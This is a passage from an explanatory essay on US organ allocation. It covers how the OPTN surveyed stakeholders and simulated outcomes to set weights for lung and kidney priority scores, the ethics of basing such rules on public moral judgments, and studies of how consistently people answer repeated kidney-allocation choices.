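Transplant hospital professionals made up 65% of the participants, and other transplant, medical or research professionals made up 11%. Another 8% worked for the organisations that recover organs, and 6% worked in tissue-matching laboratories. Patients made up 10% (roughly 43 people), and the general public and others 1% (roughly four). Most of the patient group were transplant recipients or their relatives, so at most about 20 participants can have represented the patients still waiting.

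The OPTN recruited through its own website, 11 regional meetings and ten committee meetings, which helps explain the imbalance. Larkin warns the kidney committee that "this is not a public opinion survey" and that the pooled result leans towards the preferences of hospital professionals. More effort to reach patients can change the mix. The OPTN made that effort for the lung consultation, where patients made up 31% of the 196 participants, compared with 44% for hospital professionals.

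The imbalance matters because the weights varied between groups in both consultations. On lungs, hospital professionals were the only group to rank urgency first. Staff of the organisations that recover organs ranked past living donors first, while every other group ranked them last or second to last. When participants also divided priority between urgency and survival after the transplant, hospital professionals gave urgency 56% and the general public gave it 36%.

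Both reports therefore include a second calculation that gives six groups equal weight, which can reverse the order of two priorities. Suppose only hospital professionals and the public had answered, with the lung opinions just quoted and the 65-to-1 ratio of the kidney consultation. Averaging over people would give urgency 56%, putting it ahead of survival, but averaging over the two groups would give it 46%, putting it behind.

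Weighting the groups equally would not solve the problem, though. The kidney consultation had about four members of the public, so each one's answers would count around 65 times as much as a hospital professional's, and one careless participant could shift the national figure. There is also no obvious reason to give laboratory staff and patients an equal say. Reweighting can correct for differences in how many people from each group took part, but four people would still not be representative of the public.

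### From consultation to lung policy

The lung project began with a survey and ended with a working rule, so it shows how much the survey influenced the rule. The community column below weights each group equally. Alcorn's table lists the committee's weight on hard-to-match patients as 10%, but the committee's column then adds up to only 91%. Other figures in the report imply 19%, so the table below uses that instead.

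| Attribute | Community, 2020 | Lung committee, 2020 | Policy from March 2023 | Policy since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 18% | 27% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 19% | 10% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Under 18 | 22% | 26% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Hard to match | 18% | 19% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Past living donor | 11% | 9% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Nearness (placement efficiency) | 10% | 9% | 10% | 15% |

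The 2023 policy resembles the results of the consultation but doesn't match them. It gave survival after transplant more weight than either the community or the committee had, and gave past living donors about half as much as they had. The final rule kept the community's near-equal weights for urgency and survival, whereas the old lung score had counted urgency twice as much as survival.

The committee used simulation to settle several of the other numbers. Working with the committee, Papalexopoulos and colleagues drew 10,000 random sets of weights and ran each one 20 times through the official simulator, which replays the allocation of 3,326 lungs among 6,546 patients from 2009 to 2011. They then trained simple statistical models to predict the simulator's results from the weights. These models were fast enough that the researchers could start with a result the committee wanted and find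 the weights most likely to produce it.

The committee had to decide how much weight to give a patient's nearness to the donor. As that weight falls, lungs travel farther to reach sicker patients and fewer people die waiting. Papalexopoulos and colleagues found that the gains level off at a weight of about 10%, when the median lung travels about 175 nautical miles. They also looked for the smallest weight on being a child that would keep children's transplant rates high. They found that 15–20% was enough, although an informal analysis had suggested 30%. The committee chose 10% for nearness and 20% for children.

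This is a much better way to set a weight than averaging opinions about "nearness", because the committee could see what each option would do. A curve can show that the next hundred miles of travel will save fewer lives than the last hundred, but the committee still has to make a moral judgment about whether those lives justify the flights.

### Roth's objection

Alvin Roth, an economist who helped to design kidney exchange, worried about the whole approach before the lung score took effect. In *Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021), he objects that the AHP is an orderly way to add up opinions but cannot account for how the attributes affect transplant outcomes, and that it leaves out how the weights might change the incentives for diagnosis and treatment. He therefore expected organ allocation to "continue to be in motion for the foreseeable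 future."

Part of the reply is in an article by Martha Pavlakis that Roth quotes in the same post. The survey is an early step. The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which runs the official simulations, then models a proposal to look for unintended consequences. Only after that step can a committee put forward a score for the board's approval. The lung project followed this process. Using data from more recent patients, the Registry predicted that the proposed policy would lead to about 87 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, compared with the 62 that Papalexopoulos and colleagues had predicted.

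That answers the part of the objection about outcomes, but the part about incentives is harder to answer because the simulator assumes that hospitals will keep accepting and refusing organs as they did under the old rules. Papalexopoulos and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Some participants in the kidney consultation also considered incentives. One opposed priority for urgent patients because the category was "very prone to gaming", and others wanted priority for past donors to encourage new ones. The AHP records these views as low or high ratings and cannot check whether the participants are right about how doctors and donors would behave. The position paper *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* (2026) argues that the next generation of allocation policies should be designed to account for strategic behaviour from the start.

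### What happened after the lung score began

Early results were good on the measures the simulations had covered. According to the review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, more patients got transplants and fewer died waiting, with no loss in short-term post-transplant survival. However, patients with blood group O and those whose antibodies rule out many donors still did relatively badly. The OPTN had already corrected for blood type in September 2023, six months after the start.

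The trouble came from allocation out of sequence, in which organisations that recover organs depart from the ranked list and offer an organ to someone lower down. The weights do not directly control this practice. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, reported that it had become more common for lungs and that the rise correlated with the new score. The correlation does not prove that the score caused the rise, but there is a plausible mechanism. Without fixed circles, the patients at the top of a list may be at many distant hospitals, and working through them takes time. If this explains the rise, it is the kind of change in behaviour that Roth had in mind.

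On 20 November 2025 the OPTN's board used its emergency powers to raise the weight on nearness from 10% to 15% and reduce the other weights in proportion. The change took effect on 7 May 2026. Participants in the 2020 consultation and the lung committee had both ranked nearness last of the six attributes.

The size of the change is easy to underestimate, because the board also replaced the scales that convert distance into points. The formulas in the OPTN paper give these results:

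| Nautical miles from the donor's hospital | Points before | Points since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |
| 400 | 8.4 | 12.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 3.8 |

A patient used to lose just over one point for being 1,000 miles away instead of 400. The loss is now nine points, nearly twice what a patient of blood group O gets for being hard to match. For patients in this range, distance matters about seven times as much as it did, although its headline weight rose by only half.

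In February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other patient groups, wrote to HRSA and the OPTN. The foundation said that the lung committee had unanimously opposed the change and that nobody had consulted patients. It also argued that allocation out of sequence had largely resolved itself for lungs, and cited the committee's own modelling as evidence that more patients would die waiting, especially those who are hardest to match. The OPTN argues that a ranking does little good if people do not follow it, but concedes on its consultation page for *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* that the change will not completely end allocation out of sequence.

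Public comment came after the new weights took effect and closed on 3 July 2026, according to HRSA (2026). The emergency change expires after 12 months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. The lung weights have changed in response to evidence and pressure from regulators, but since 2020 the OPTN has not repeated the survey to find out whether the community's priorities have changed.

### Why the kidney score stalled

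The kidney committee had reached the simulation stage but was still consulting in early 2025. Wood, Lyden and colleagues write in *Match-Run Analysis for Designing and Evaluating Allocation Policies* that the Registry received a modelling request in March 2023 and reported that July. In comments collected in OPTN's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), some people saw the score as promising and fairer, while one thought it closely resembled a scheme the community had rejected years before.

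In July 2025, the federal government announced that the OPTN would pause all new policy work on continuous distribution, for every organ, and deal with allocation out of sequence first (HRSA, *Modernization in Action*, 2025). In a September memo, *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, Lynch (2025) wrote that the main reason was that the OPTN had limited money and more urgent problems, including the safety of organ donation. To resume, the OPTN would have to submit a plan to remedy allocation out of sequence in lungs, and another to monitor and limit it in whichever organ came next. Lynch gave the heart, not the kidney, as an example of the next organ.

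HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) described the pause in January as lasting until that remedial work was complete. HRSA's update in May covered the lung change but did not announce a restart for kidneys. Pavlakis expected a kidney policy to take about a year to implement after board approval. Even if work resumed soon after May, the kidney score is almost certainly still a plan in late 2026, and the answers from 2022 have not been used to decide who gets a kidney.

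### 50,000 policies to choose from

The committee's simulation tools became much faster during the kidney project. In *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy*, Pivo, Alcorn and colleagues (2025) cut the time needed to simulate a year of kidney allocation from more than six hours to about 15 seconds, using the same underlying model. They present results from 50,000 simulated policies. Run one after another, these would take about 34 years with the old software and about nine days with the new. The committee behind the previous overhaul of US kidney allocation spent a decade on it and simulated well over 30 options, but nowhere near thousands.

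When a committee can test so few options, whoever proposes them has a lot of influence, and a survey of weights is a reasonable way to decide where to begin. With 50,000 results, the committee can start from the outcomes it wants and let an optimiser find the weights. Pivo and colleagues built a website where committee members could do this themselves, and they highlight four policies that each balance the objectives differently. After an optimiser rules out any policy that another beats on every objective, the committee still has to choose among the rest, where doing better on one objective means doing worse on another.

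Papalexopoulos and colleagues think this could give the public a way to take part, because people can say which outcomes they want without having to guess which weights would produce them. That seems right. It is painful to consider how many extra deaths would justify a given reduction in travel, but a patient can understand the question, and the answer would be more informative than a rating of 7 on a 9-point scale. So far, however, only committee members have had access to the website. The 431 participants in 2022 gave their ratings before the first kidney simulation. The OPTN has not since asked them which of the four policies they would prefer, or decided whether their answer should bind the committee.

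## Should a medical system defer to people's moral judgments?

The OPTN treats its survey results as advice to committees. Freedman's prototype applied survey scores directly, but only to break ties. Both approaches defer somewhat to public judgment, and hardly anyone wants the public to decide everything. John Dickerson, a computer scientist who helped build the prototype, says in The Outline's *Should AI decide who gets a kidney* that he doubts anyone on the team is "actually advocating for fully crowdsourcing the organ allocation process". People disagree about how much public judgments should count and what should override them.

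### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

Freedman and colleagues distinguish three ways of building moral judgments into software. In a top-down approach, programmers start with an ethical theory and the computer applies it to the facts. In a bottom-up approach, programmers train the software on people's judgments about concrete problems, without assuming an ethical theory. In a hybrid approach, people choose which features of a case matter, and the software learns from their decisions how much each feature counts.

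Anyone working from the top down has to pick a moral theory, and the theories disagree about ordinary cases. One example is the earlier choice between a patient with ten more years of predicted life and one who has waited four years longer. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would normally choose the first. Someone who thinks waiting creates a claim would choose the second. A strict egalitarian might toss a coin so that both have the same chance.

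Most theories are also too vague to program. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, discuss the well-known medical principles of respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. A doctor can keep all four in mind, but a programmer needs to know how much good outweighs how much injustice, which the principles don't specify. Simple rules are easier to program but can be disastrous. Conitzer (2024), in *Why should we ever automate moral decision making?*, points out that a crude utilitarian rule might have doctors kill a patient with a minor illness to give the organs to others. Software can use the precise frameworks of logic, probability and game theory, but Conitzer thinks ethics has no broadly accepted framework of this kind and is unlikely to get one soon.

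A bottom-up system avoids having to choose a moral theory. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg imagine perhaps 1,000 people who each describe 100 moral problems in their own words and judge 100 problems written by others. The software then learns to predict the verdicts from the wording. They worry about how much data this would take, but that is less of a concern now that language models learn from far more human writing than any such survey could collect. They also worry that the software might predict which patient people would favour without giving any reason that a person would recognise. This is harder to dismiss, because a patient who is passed over for a kidney deserves such a reason.

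The kidney exchange prototype is a hybrid, so its operators could at least tell a patient that age or drinking made the difference. But its designers still made large moral choices themselves, such as deciding without respondents' input that the number of transplants always comes first.

### The case for deference

Conitzer considers learning from people perhaps the most promising approach for now. The usual argument for it runs like this:

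1. An allocation system cannot run without value weights.
2. No ethical theory is both widely accepted and precise enough to supply them.
3. People's moral judgments can supply them.
4. The system should therefore take its weights from people's moral judgments.

The premises seem true, but the conclusion does not follow. A committee of doctors or a parliament could also supply the weights. Disagreement among ethicists is a reason not to program in one theory, but supporters of deference still have to explain why the weights should come from a survey.

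One explanation is that the people affected have a claim to be heard. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg add that the public pays for public hospitals, which gives it some right to have its values represented. In transplantation, the public also supplies the organs. This is a good argument for consulting people, but a right to be consulted is weaker than a right to have one's answer adopted. The OPTN could respect people's right to be consulted by reading the survey results, and then choose different weights.

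Another reason to defer is that engineers lack the authority to make these choices themselves. An engineer who chooses the rule for breaking ties gains power over patients that nobody granted. Knowing how to write matching software doesn't qualify someone to decide whether drinkers should wait longer. Partly to avoid imposing their own assumptions, Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg ask survey participants which features matter. The argument is strong against engineers and companies but weaker against a public body that answers to an elected government, because such a body arguably has more authority than a few hundred people recruited online.

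People may also be readier to accept a rule they helped to make. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg expect that a hospital that ignores the public's values might lose some of its support, and transplant services depend on donors' goodwill. When the OPTN changed the lung weights, patient groups complained about the change and said that nobody had consulted them. There is still little direct evidence that involving people makes them more accepting. The pilot survey in *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* found that 69.2% of 172 lay people in Britain thought AI acceptable in liver allocation, but those respondents had neither helped to shape a rule nor lost out under one.

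Perhaps the best argument for deference is that nobody can avoid relying on someone's moral intuitions. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, note that ethical theories rest partly on a handful of philosophers' intuitions about cases. Philosophers may have thought harder than most people, but their backgrounds are unusual, and the wording of a question can sway them too. Anyone who wants to exclude the public's intuitions therefore has to show that those intuitions are less trustworthy than the philosophers'.

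### The Seattle committee

Lay people have decided before which kidney patients would be treated. In the early 1960s, doctors in Seattle began keeping people with kidney failure alive with long-term dialysis. Treatment cost $15,000 a year, and the trial at Swedish Hospital had room for only ten patients. In 1961 the county medical society appointed seven people to choose them: a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. Alexander (1962), who reported on the committee for LIFE magazine, described its unpaid, anonymous members as a microcosm of society.

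Doctors first screened out medically unsuitable candidates. One doctor recalled telling the committee that, for choosing among the rest, "there were no guidelines, they were on their own". The members listed factors to weigh, including age, sex, marital status, number of dependants, income, net worth, education, occupation and future potential. They considered only residents of Washington State, a rule that eliminated their first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state. The doctors also advised them to reject everyone over 45 and all children. Some of the doctors' reasons were medical, but they also feared that accepting a child would mean rejecting a parent with children to support, which was a value judgment.

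The members reconstructed one meeting for Alexander from memory. They had two places for five candidates. The banker pointed out that a housewife from Walla Walla could not afford to move her family to Seattle for the treatment. The housewife on the committee noted that a chemist and an accountant had the best education. The surgeon took one man's church work as a sign of character. The labour leader thought a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. They chose an aircraft worker with six children and the churchgoing businessman, who had three.

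Alexander's account doesn't suggest that these people were cruel or careless. The minister was troubled by the principle of making such choices, but found the right decision clear in every case. Without an agreed rule, conscientious people favoured patients who lived in ways they admired. According to Northwest Kidney Centers' *Magic Moments*, many historians trace modern bioethics to the dilemmas this committee raised. The committee closed in 1971, when the state had enough money to treat every patient whom doctors referred. In 1972 Congress extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to people with kidney failure. Money can't produce donor kidneys in the way it could buy more dialysis machines.

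Keswani and colleagues surveyed people about fictional patients who differed in their number of children, their past crimes and the hours they could work after a transplant. These are close to the Seattle committee's criteria of dependants, character and future potential. A rule with weights learned from such a survey would be fairer than the committee in one respect, since it would treat like cases alike and outsiders could inspect it. But that wouldn't make social worth a good reason to give someone a kidney.

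### When the majority may be wrong

Rogowski and John (2024) observe in *Preferences as fairness judgments* that a value judgment can be popular without being justified. A survey shows what people prefer, but we need a further moral premise to conclude that a health service should act on those preferences.

A medical system that defers to people's moral judgments may reproduce their prejudices. Savulescu and colleagues discuss the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people judged whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Respondents tended to favour people of high social status, people of healthy weight and people who were obeying the law. The philosopher John Harris called the experiment "useless" as a guide to policy. Savulescu and colleagues do not go that far, but they point out that beliefs about the inferiority of women and of other races were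 once nearly universal. A survey taken at the time would have recorded those beliefs as the public's moral judgments.

Drinking is a harder case, because disapproval of it is not obviously prejudice. Freedman's respondents penalised heavy drinkers severely. Most participants in the preliminary surveys that Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe also thought that smoking and alcohol or drug abuse should count, even if they occurred before diagnosis. One defence is that people bear some responsibility for illnesses they cause themselves. But as Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg note, nobody can be certain that drinking caused a given patient's kidney disease, and Freedman's patient descriptions mentioned only the habit. Freedman's respondents may have been penalising a way of life rather than a fault that led to the need for a kidney.

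Supporters of deference can reply that designers should leave out whatever people reject as grounds for priority. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would ask people which features should count and which should not, then sort the features into accepted, rejected and disputed. In their early results, the vast majority of people rejected race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, political beliefs, wealth and reliance on government assistance. Excluding these features would have ruled out some of what the Seattle committee considered. People were divided over mental health, criminal records and dependants.

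This reply relies on the majority to correct its own prejudices, so a prejudice that most people endorse will remain. In Freedman's first survey, more people supported using criminal record than opposed it, and it was excluded only because few people mentioned it. Rejected features can also affect decisions through proxies, since a postcode often indicates race and wealth.

Leaving a feature out of the survey also doesn't keep it out of the predictions. *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of US priority systems, describes how the original index of donor kidney quality treated a Black donor's kidney as about 20% more likely to fail than an otherwise identical one. This led hospitals to discard more of these kidneys. Removing race from the formula only reduced how often it correctly ranked two kidneys from 64.0% to 63.9%. A system could follow the public's rejection of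 race in its value weights and still use race in a prediction that survey respondents never saw.

Law and individual rights can set firmer limits. In the United States, a federal regulation called the Final Rule has required equitable organ allocation since 2000. Rogowski and John report that the German health system, partly on constitutional grounds, refuses to ration treatment solely by cost per quality-adjusted life year, a unit that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. A German government commission on driverless cars went further and prohibited any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution in unavoidable accidents. A similar rule for kidneys would forbid the preference for younger patients that Freedman's respondents showed.

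Under such limits, the public is not the final authority, because a right can't protect people if it gives way whenever a survey goes against it. The limits also leave a lot undecided, including how to balance urgency against survival. The same Final Rule allows the US liver system to put the sickest patients first and the kidney survival score to favour those expected to live longest after a transplant.

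### Correcting what people say

Some bad answers come from ignorance, and better information might correct them. Thurgood Marshall, a US Supreme Court justice, argued in the 1970s that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that later research confirmed this, and they want to apply the same idea to decisions about who gets a kidney. Researchers would give different groups no information, some, a moderate amount or a lot, and measure how their judgments changed. They could also check for confusion by describing patients with three, six or nine features. An AI system would then predict what people would decide if they were informed, rational and impartial. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call this "artificial improved democracy" and acknowledge that they have not tested all of these methods.

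Informing people before they answer is importantly different from correcting their answers afterwards. Freedman's respondents could easily have been told the usual outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission, and their judgments would still have been their own. If software instead infers what they would have said, the system defers to a judgment that nobody has made. Rogowski and John object that idealised preferences cannot be observed and that defining them requires difficult value judgments. Whoever decides what counts as bias or confusion would also have much of the power that deference was supposed to take from designers.

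A more modest proposal is to use public preferences as one input to ethical reasoning. *From public preferences to ethical policy* (Savulescu, Kahane and Gyngell, 2019) argues that preferences should shape policy only after screening for bias, and only to the degree that they match major ethical theories. In a later article, they describe a procedure with two main steps. Policymakers first discard answers that depend on wording or passing mood, and check that respondents understood the question and represent the population. Then a group that may include ethicists, lawyers, medical experts and members of the public compares the remaining preferences with the leading theories. A preference gains support from each theory that agrees with it, and the group drops any preference that most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is.

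Savulescu and colleagues apply this to the driverless car results. The preference for saving women over men fails, because utilitarians have no general reason to favour either sex, and Kantians, who stress equal dignity, reject the distinction outright. Contractualists, who ask what rule people would choose without knowing who they would be, reject it too, because someone who might be either sex would want an equal chance. The theories differ on age. Utilitarians favour the young, who have more life ahead of them, and contractualists plausibly do as well, but the Kantian view behind the German rule forbids this.

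Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for handling a widespread intuition that some theories support and others reject. This is a serious gap because age is one of the main disputes in kidney allocation. Their useful principle is that public attitudes should count for much more where reasonable people disagree than where ethicists agree. The public would then choose among ethically defensible weights, much as Freedman's scores are used to choose among equally large sets of transplants. The question of how many years of predicted life a year of waiting is worth seems well suited to this approach, because many answers are defensible and no theory singles one out. A penalty for obesity would first have to be shown to be ethically defensible. This is probably the most defensible kind of deference, but it is much weaker than setting the weights by survey.

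### Averages and agreement

Even when every individual preference is acceptable, the average can be one that nobody chose. Suppose half the public wants 80% of the weight on waiting time and 20% on survival, and the other half wants the reverse. The average is an even split. Rogowski and John warn that average preferences may not match any actual person's, and that small minorities can disappear from the average.

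One proposal is to seek agreement among stakeholders and experts, who would meet, argue and settle on a set of weights, with an acceptable range around each. A population survey would then test whether a fixed share of the public, such as two-thirds, prefers weights within those ranges. If not, the group would have to justify its choice. The survey checks a small group that one confident speaker might dominate, and the discussion gives minorities a chance to object before anyone calculates an average. Nobody has yet shown that the procedure would produce agreement.

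People might agree to a predictable rule that could later count against them, because it gives them a better chance of getting urgent care than case-by-case rationing. This reasoning is strongest when they do not know how they will fare. A disabled person who already knows that the rule would give them lower priority has much less reason to consent. Rogowski and John accept this, and also that people in a weak position may consent to a bad rule because the alternative is worse. People therefore still need rights even when they have agreed to a rule.

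Some people may not want to trade one patient's claims against another's at all. Rogowski and John mention surveys that asked how many patients of one kind were worth as many of another. The answers did not multiply consistently, as they would have if people had been using a single scale of value. This may be because respondents thought patients had equal claims to treatment. A survey that forces a choice between two patients cannot record that view. The survey website run by Sinnott-Armstrong, Skorburg and their team lets people flip a coin instead. They suggest that a coin flip may mean the respondent sees no significant difference between the patients. It could also mean that the respondent sees a difference but thinks it should not count.

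### Whose judgments?

Stakeholders do not all want the same rule, as several studies summarised by Keswani and colleagues show. Krütli and colleagues found that ethicists, health professionals and the general public differed significantly in how they evaluated organ allocation policies that struck different balances between equity and overall benefit. Tong and colleagues found that kidney specialists tended to put patients' health first and preferred to leave social questions to policymakers. In studies by Gibbons and colleagues in Britain and Tong and colleagues in Australia, patients and transplant recipients thought that both medical facts, such as tissue match, and personal ones, such as age, were relevant, but they disagreed about how to balance benefit against equal access.

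The rule therefore depends partly on who is asked. The specialists, who know most about the medicine, did not claim that the social questions were theirs to decide, yet hospital professionals gave about two-thirds of the answers in the US kidney consultation.

Patients have the most direct claim to be heard, but they have the most to gain from particular answers. Someone who has waited eight years has an obvious interest in a high weight on waiting time. Research on driverless cars shows how much a personal stake can matter. Savulescu and colleagues cite a study in which 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives. When asked to rate their willingness to buy various cars on a scale up to 100, participants gave 50 to a car that protected them and their family, and 19 to one that would sacrifice them. Healthy members of the public have less at stake in kidney allocation,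 which may make them more impartial, but they know less about life on dialysis.

It would help to divide the work, so that clinicians supply the predictions, lawyers and ethicists identify the limits, and patients and the public choose the weights within those limits. Some disagreements might then shrink. If hospital staff favour urgent patients because they have watched people die waiting, members of the public who learn the same facts may move towards the staff's view. Any remaining gap is a difference in values, and no statistical method can determine how much a dialysis patient's vote should count relative to a taxpayer's.

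### The rule and the single case

Deferring to people on a general rule is different from deferring to them about a particular patient. The Seattle committee decided individual cases with almost no rules to guide it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg describe a transplant surgeon who was woken by a phone call at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. People who answer general questions in advance, about patients they will never meet, avoid the worst of these problems.

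Conitzer gives two further reasons for letting software apply a rule. A policy that everyone can inspect beforehand is easier to test for bias, and nobody can bribe the software. In kidney exchange, the software would still depend on moral choices even if a committee made the final decision. The committee could consider only a shortlist of the possible sets of swaps, and the software needs value weights to ensure that the shortlist contains the best options.

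But any rule will miss something. Many people think that having five children is a reason to give a parent a kidney, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg point out that the same people might disregard the children if the patient had been convicted of child abuse. Someone should therefore be able to overrule the software. Conitzer notes that this power brings back the opportunity for favouritism, while a promise never to use it makes a bad rule more dangerous. As a compromise, Conitzer suggests allowing overruling only when a supermajority of human judges agrees.

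A panel vote could work for Britain's quarterly kidney exchange, where the panel would have time to meet. It would be much harder with a deceased donor's kidney, which deteriorates by the hour. The American trouble with out-of-sequence allocation suggests what can happen when organisations can depart from the list without such a vote.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would leave the decision with the surgeon and use AI as a second opinion. The software would learn from the surgeon's judgments in hundreds of earlier comparisons, then predict what the surgeon would decide without ignorance, confusion or bias. If the prediction differed from the surgeon's choice, the surgeon would have reason to reconsider or call the ethics committee. This could make a tired surgeon more consistent, but the software's advice would reflect the surgeon's values, not the public's. Two surgeons with different values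 could get opposite advice about the same two patients.

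## Do people give the same answer when asked again?

Software that gives a tired surgeon a second opinion uses the surgeon's earlier answers, and a rule built from a survey uses the public's. Both depend on people giving much the same answers on another day. Two teams with some of the same members tested this for kidney allocation by showing people the same pairs of patients repeatedly. Nearly everyone gave the same answer every time when one patient was clearly the stronger candidate, but when the choice was hard, people typically went against their own usual answer 10% to 20% of the time.

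### The same patients, ten times in two weeks

Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people for a first study and 82 for a second through Prolific, a website that recruits people for research. They asked participants to complete ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 choices between two fictional patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, once in the first study and twice in the second, so anyone who finished the second study saw each of these pairs 20 times. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make the repeats hard to spot.

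They meant three of the six pairs to be easy and three to be hard. This is one of the hard ones from the second study:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained from the transplant | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Hours of work per week afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Participants chose A 52.9% of the time. An even split like this could mean that everyone was guessing, or that people held firm but opposite views. To tell these apart, the researchers measured response stability:

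response stability = times the person gave their own more frequent answer / times the person saw the pair

Someone who picks A on 16 of 20 occasions has a response stability of 80%. The lowest possible value is 50%, though someone who tossed a coin each time would average about 59% over 20 showings, because chance rarely produces exactly ten of each answer. The average for this pair was 86.4%, so most participants favored one option, and the even split came mainly from disagreement between people. Stability varied widely, from fifteen people who never changed their answer to eight who gave their usual answer less than 70% of the time.

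The other pairs in the second study followed the same pattern. Average stability was at least 99% on each of the three easy pairs and between 85.8% and 87.9% on the three hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 people whose answers the researchers analysed were perfectly stable on all six pairs. Few of the changes can have been misclicks, because participants had to confirm each choice and went back less than 2% of the time.

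In the first study, two of the three supposedly hard pairs did not divide people much, with about 92% of choices going to the same patient. The third split people 59 to 41 and had a stability of 89.7%. According to the paper's abstract, answers to controversial pairs changed about 10–18% of the time, but the rates in its tables are 10% to 14% for the four pairs that actually divided participants.

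Even these rates understate how much people's answers would change between two surveys. They count departures from a person's usual answer, but a survey taken on a single day can't show which answer is usual. Someone who gives their usual answer 90% of the time will give two different answers on two occasions 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1, plus 0.1 × 0.9). For the pair in the table, the published average and spread imply that two randomly chosen answers from the same person would differ about 20% of the time, so a survey repeated on another day would record a different answer from roughly one person in five.

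### A larger study with more trade-offs

With 19 people analysed in one study and 52 in the other, Boerstler and colleagues could say little about how instability varies. Keswani and colleagues recruited 1,410 people through the survey company Qualtrics and invited them to five sessions, again with 60 comparisons in each. Their fictional patients differed in eight features, not five. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, and the researchers varied the number of trade-offs in them:

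- In two pairs, one feature favoured one patient and the other seven favoured the other.
- In two pairs, two features favoured each patient and the remaining four were identical.
- In two pairs, four features favoured each patient.

In one of the middle pairs, both patients had waited five years and would gain ten years of life. One was obese, had no children, did not drink and had no criminal record. The other was of normal weight, had three children, had one drink a day and had two convictions for violent crimes.

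Depending on the pair, participants went against their usual answer about 6–20% of the time, and least often on the two pairs with the fewest trade-offs. (One sentence in the paper defines response stability as the share of answers that deviate from the usual one. The formula counts the share that match it, and the results follow the formula.)

The low end of this range is well above the 1% or less that Boerstler and colleagues found on their easy pairs. One likely reason is that a choice can still be hard when seven features favor the same patient. In one such pair, the patient who was worse in seven ways would gain 15 years of life and the other would gain 10, so anyone who cares mostly about years of life would have to think about it. Participants saw each pair only six to ten times. Over so few showings, someone tossing a coin would average a stability of 62–66%, so the 80% at the high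 end is roughly midway between tossing a coin and never changing.

Which pairs are hard depends on the person. Both teams used each participant's answers to estimate how much that participant cared about each feature, and used those weights to calculate how close the repeated pairs were. People were less stable on pairs that were close by their own weights. The number of differences between the patients did not explain how stable people were on its own. The patients in one of the easy pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study differed in all five features, and people were 99% stable on that pair.

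Boerstler and colleagues point out that unreliable answers to close calls are a problem for anyone learning value weights from a survey, because close calls are the most informative questions. If one patient is better in every respect, a designer learns nothing from the answer about how many years of waiting should offset a year of predicted life. The designer learns that number by finding the point at which people begin to hesitate, and their answers are least reliable near that point.

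Dropout may also have affected the results. Of the 1,410 recruits, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 of those gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. Similarly, only 35% of recruits in Boerstler and colleagues' second study answered every question. People who persist with a repetitive survey are probably more careful than people who give up, so the general public's answers might be less stable than these figures suggest. But answering near-identical questions for the fifth time may also make people more careless than they would be in a single survey.

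All the participants were lay people with nothing at stake, judging hypothetical patients. Transplant doctors, who make such judgments for a living, and patients, who have thought about the issue for years, might change their answers less often, but neither team tested this. Expertise may help less than one would hope, since researchers have found that some irrelevant factors influence the moral judgments of professional moral philosophers as well as lay people.

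### Did people's priorities change as a whole?

The repeated pairs test only six choices. Someone might answer all six consistently while gradually giving more weight to waiting time, or might change one answer without any broader shift. Keswani and colleagues therefore fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session. They asked two of these models to choose between the patients in 10,000 random pairs, and measured how often the models agreed:

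model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pairs for which the two models choose the same patient. Chance agreement is the share expected if each model chose at random but kept its overall rate of picking Patient A. A result of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose a respondent, Robin, sees one repeated pair six times over three sessions and answers A, A, B, A, A, A. Robin's usual answer is A, so the response stability for that pair is 5/6, or 83%.

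Now suppose the model of Robin's first session picks Patient A in 50% of the random pairs and the model of the second session does so in 60%. By chance, both would pick A in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of pairs and both would pick B in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%, which makes a chance agreement of 50%. If the models actually agree on 84% of pairs, then

model stability = (0.84 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.68

Robin's two models have covered about two-thirds of the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

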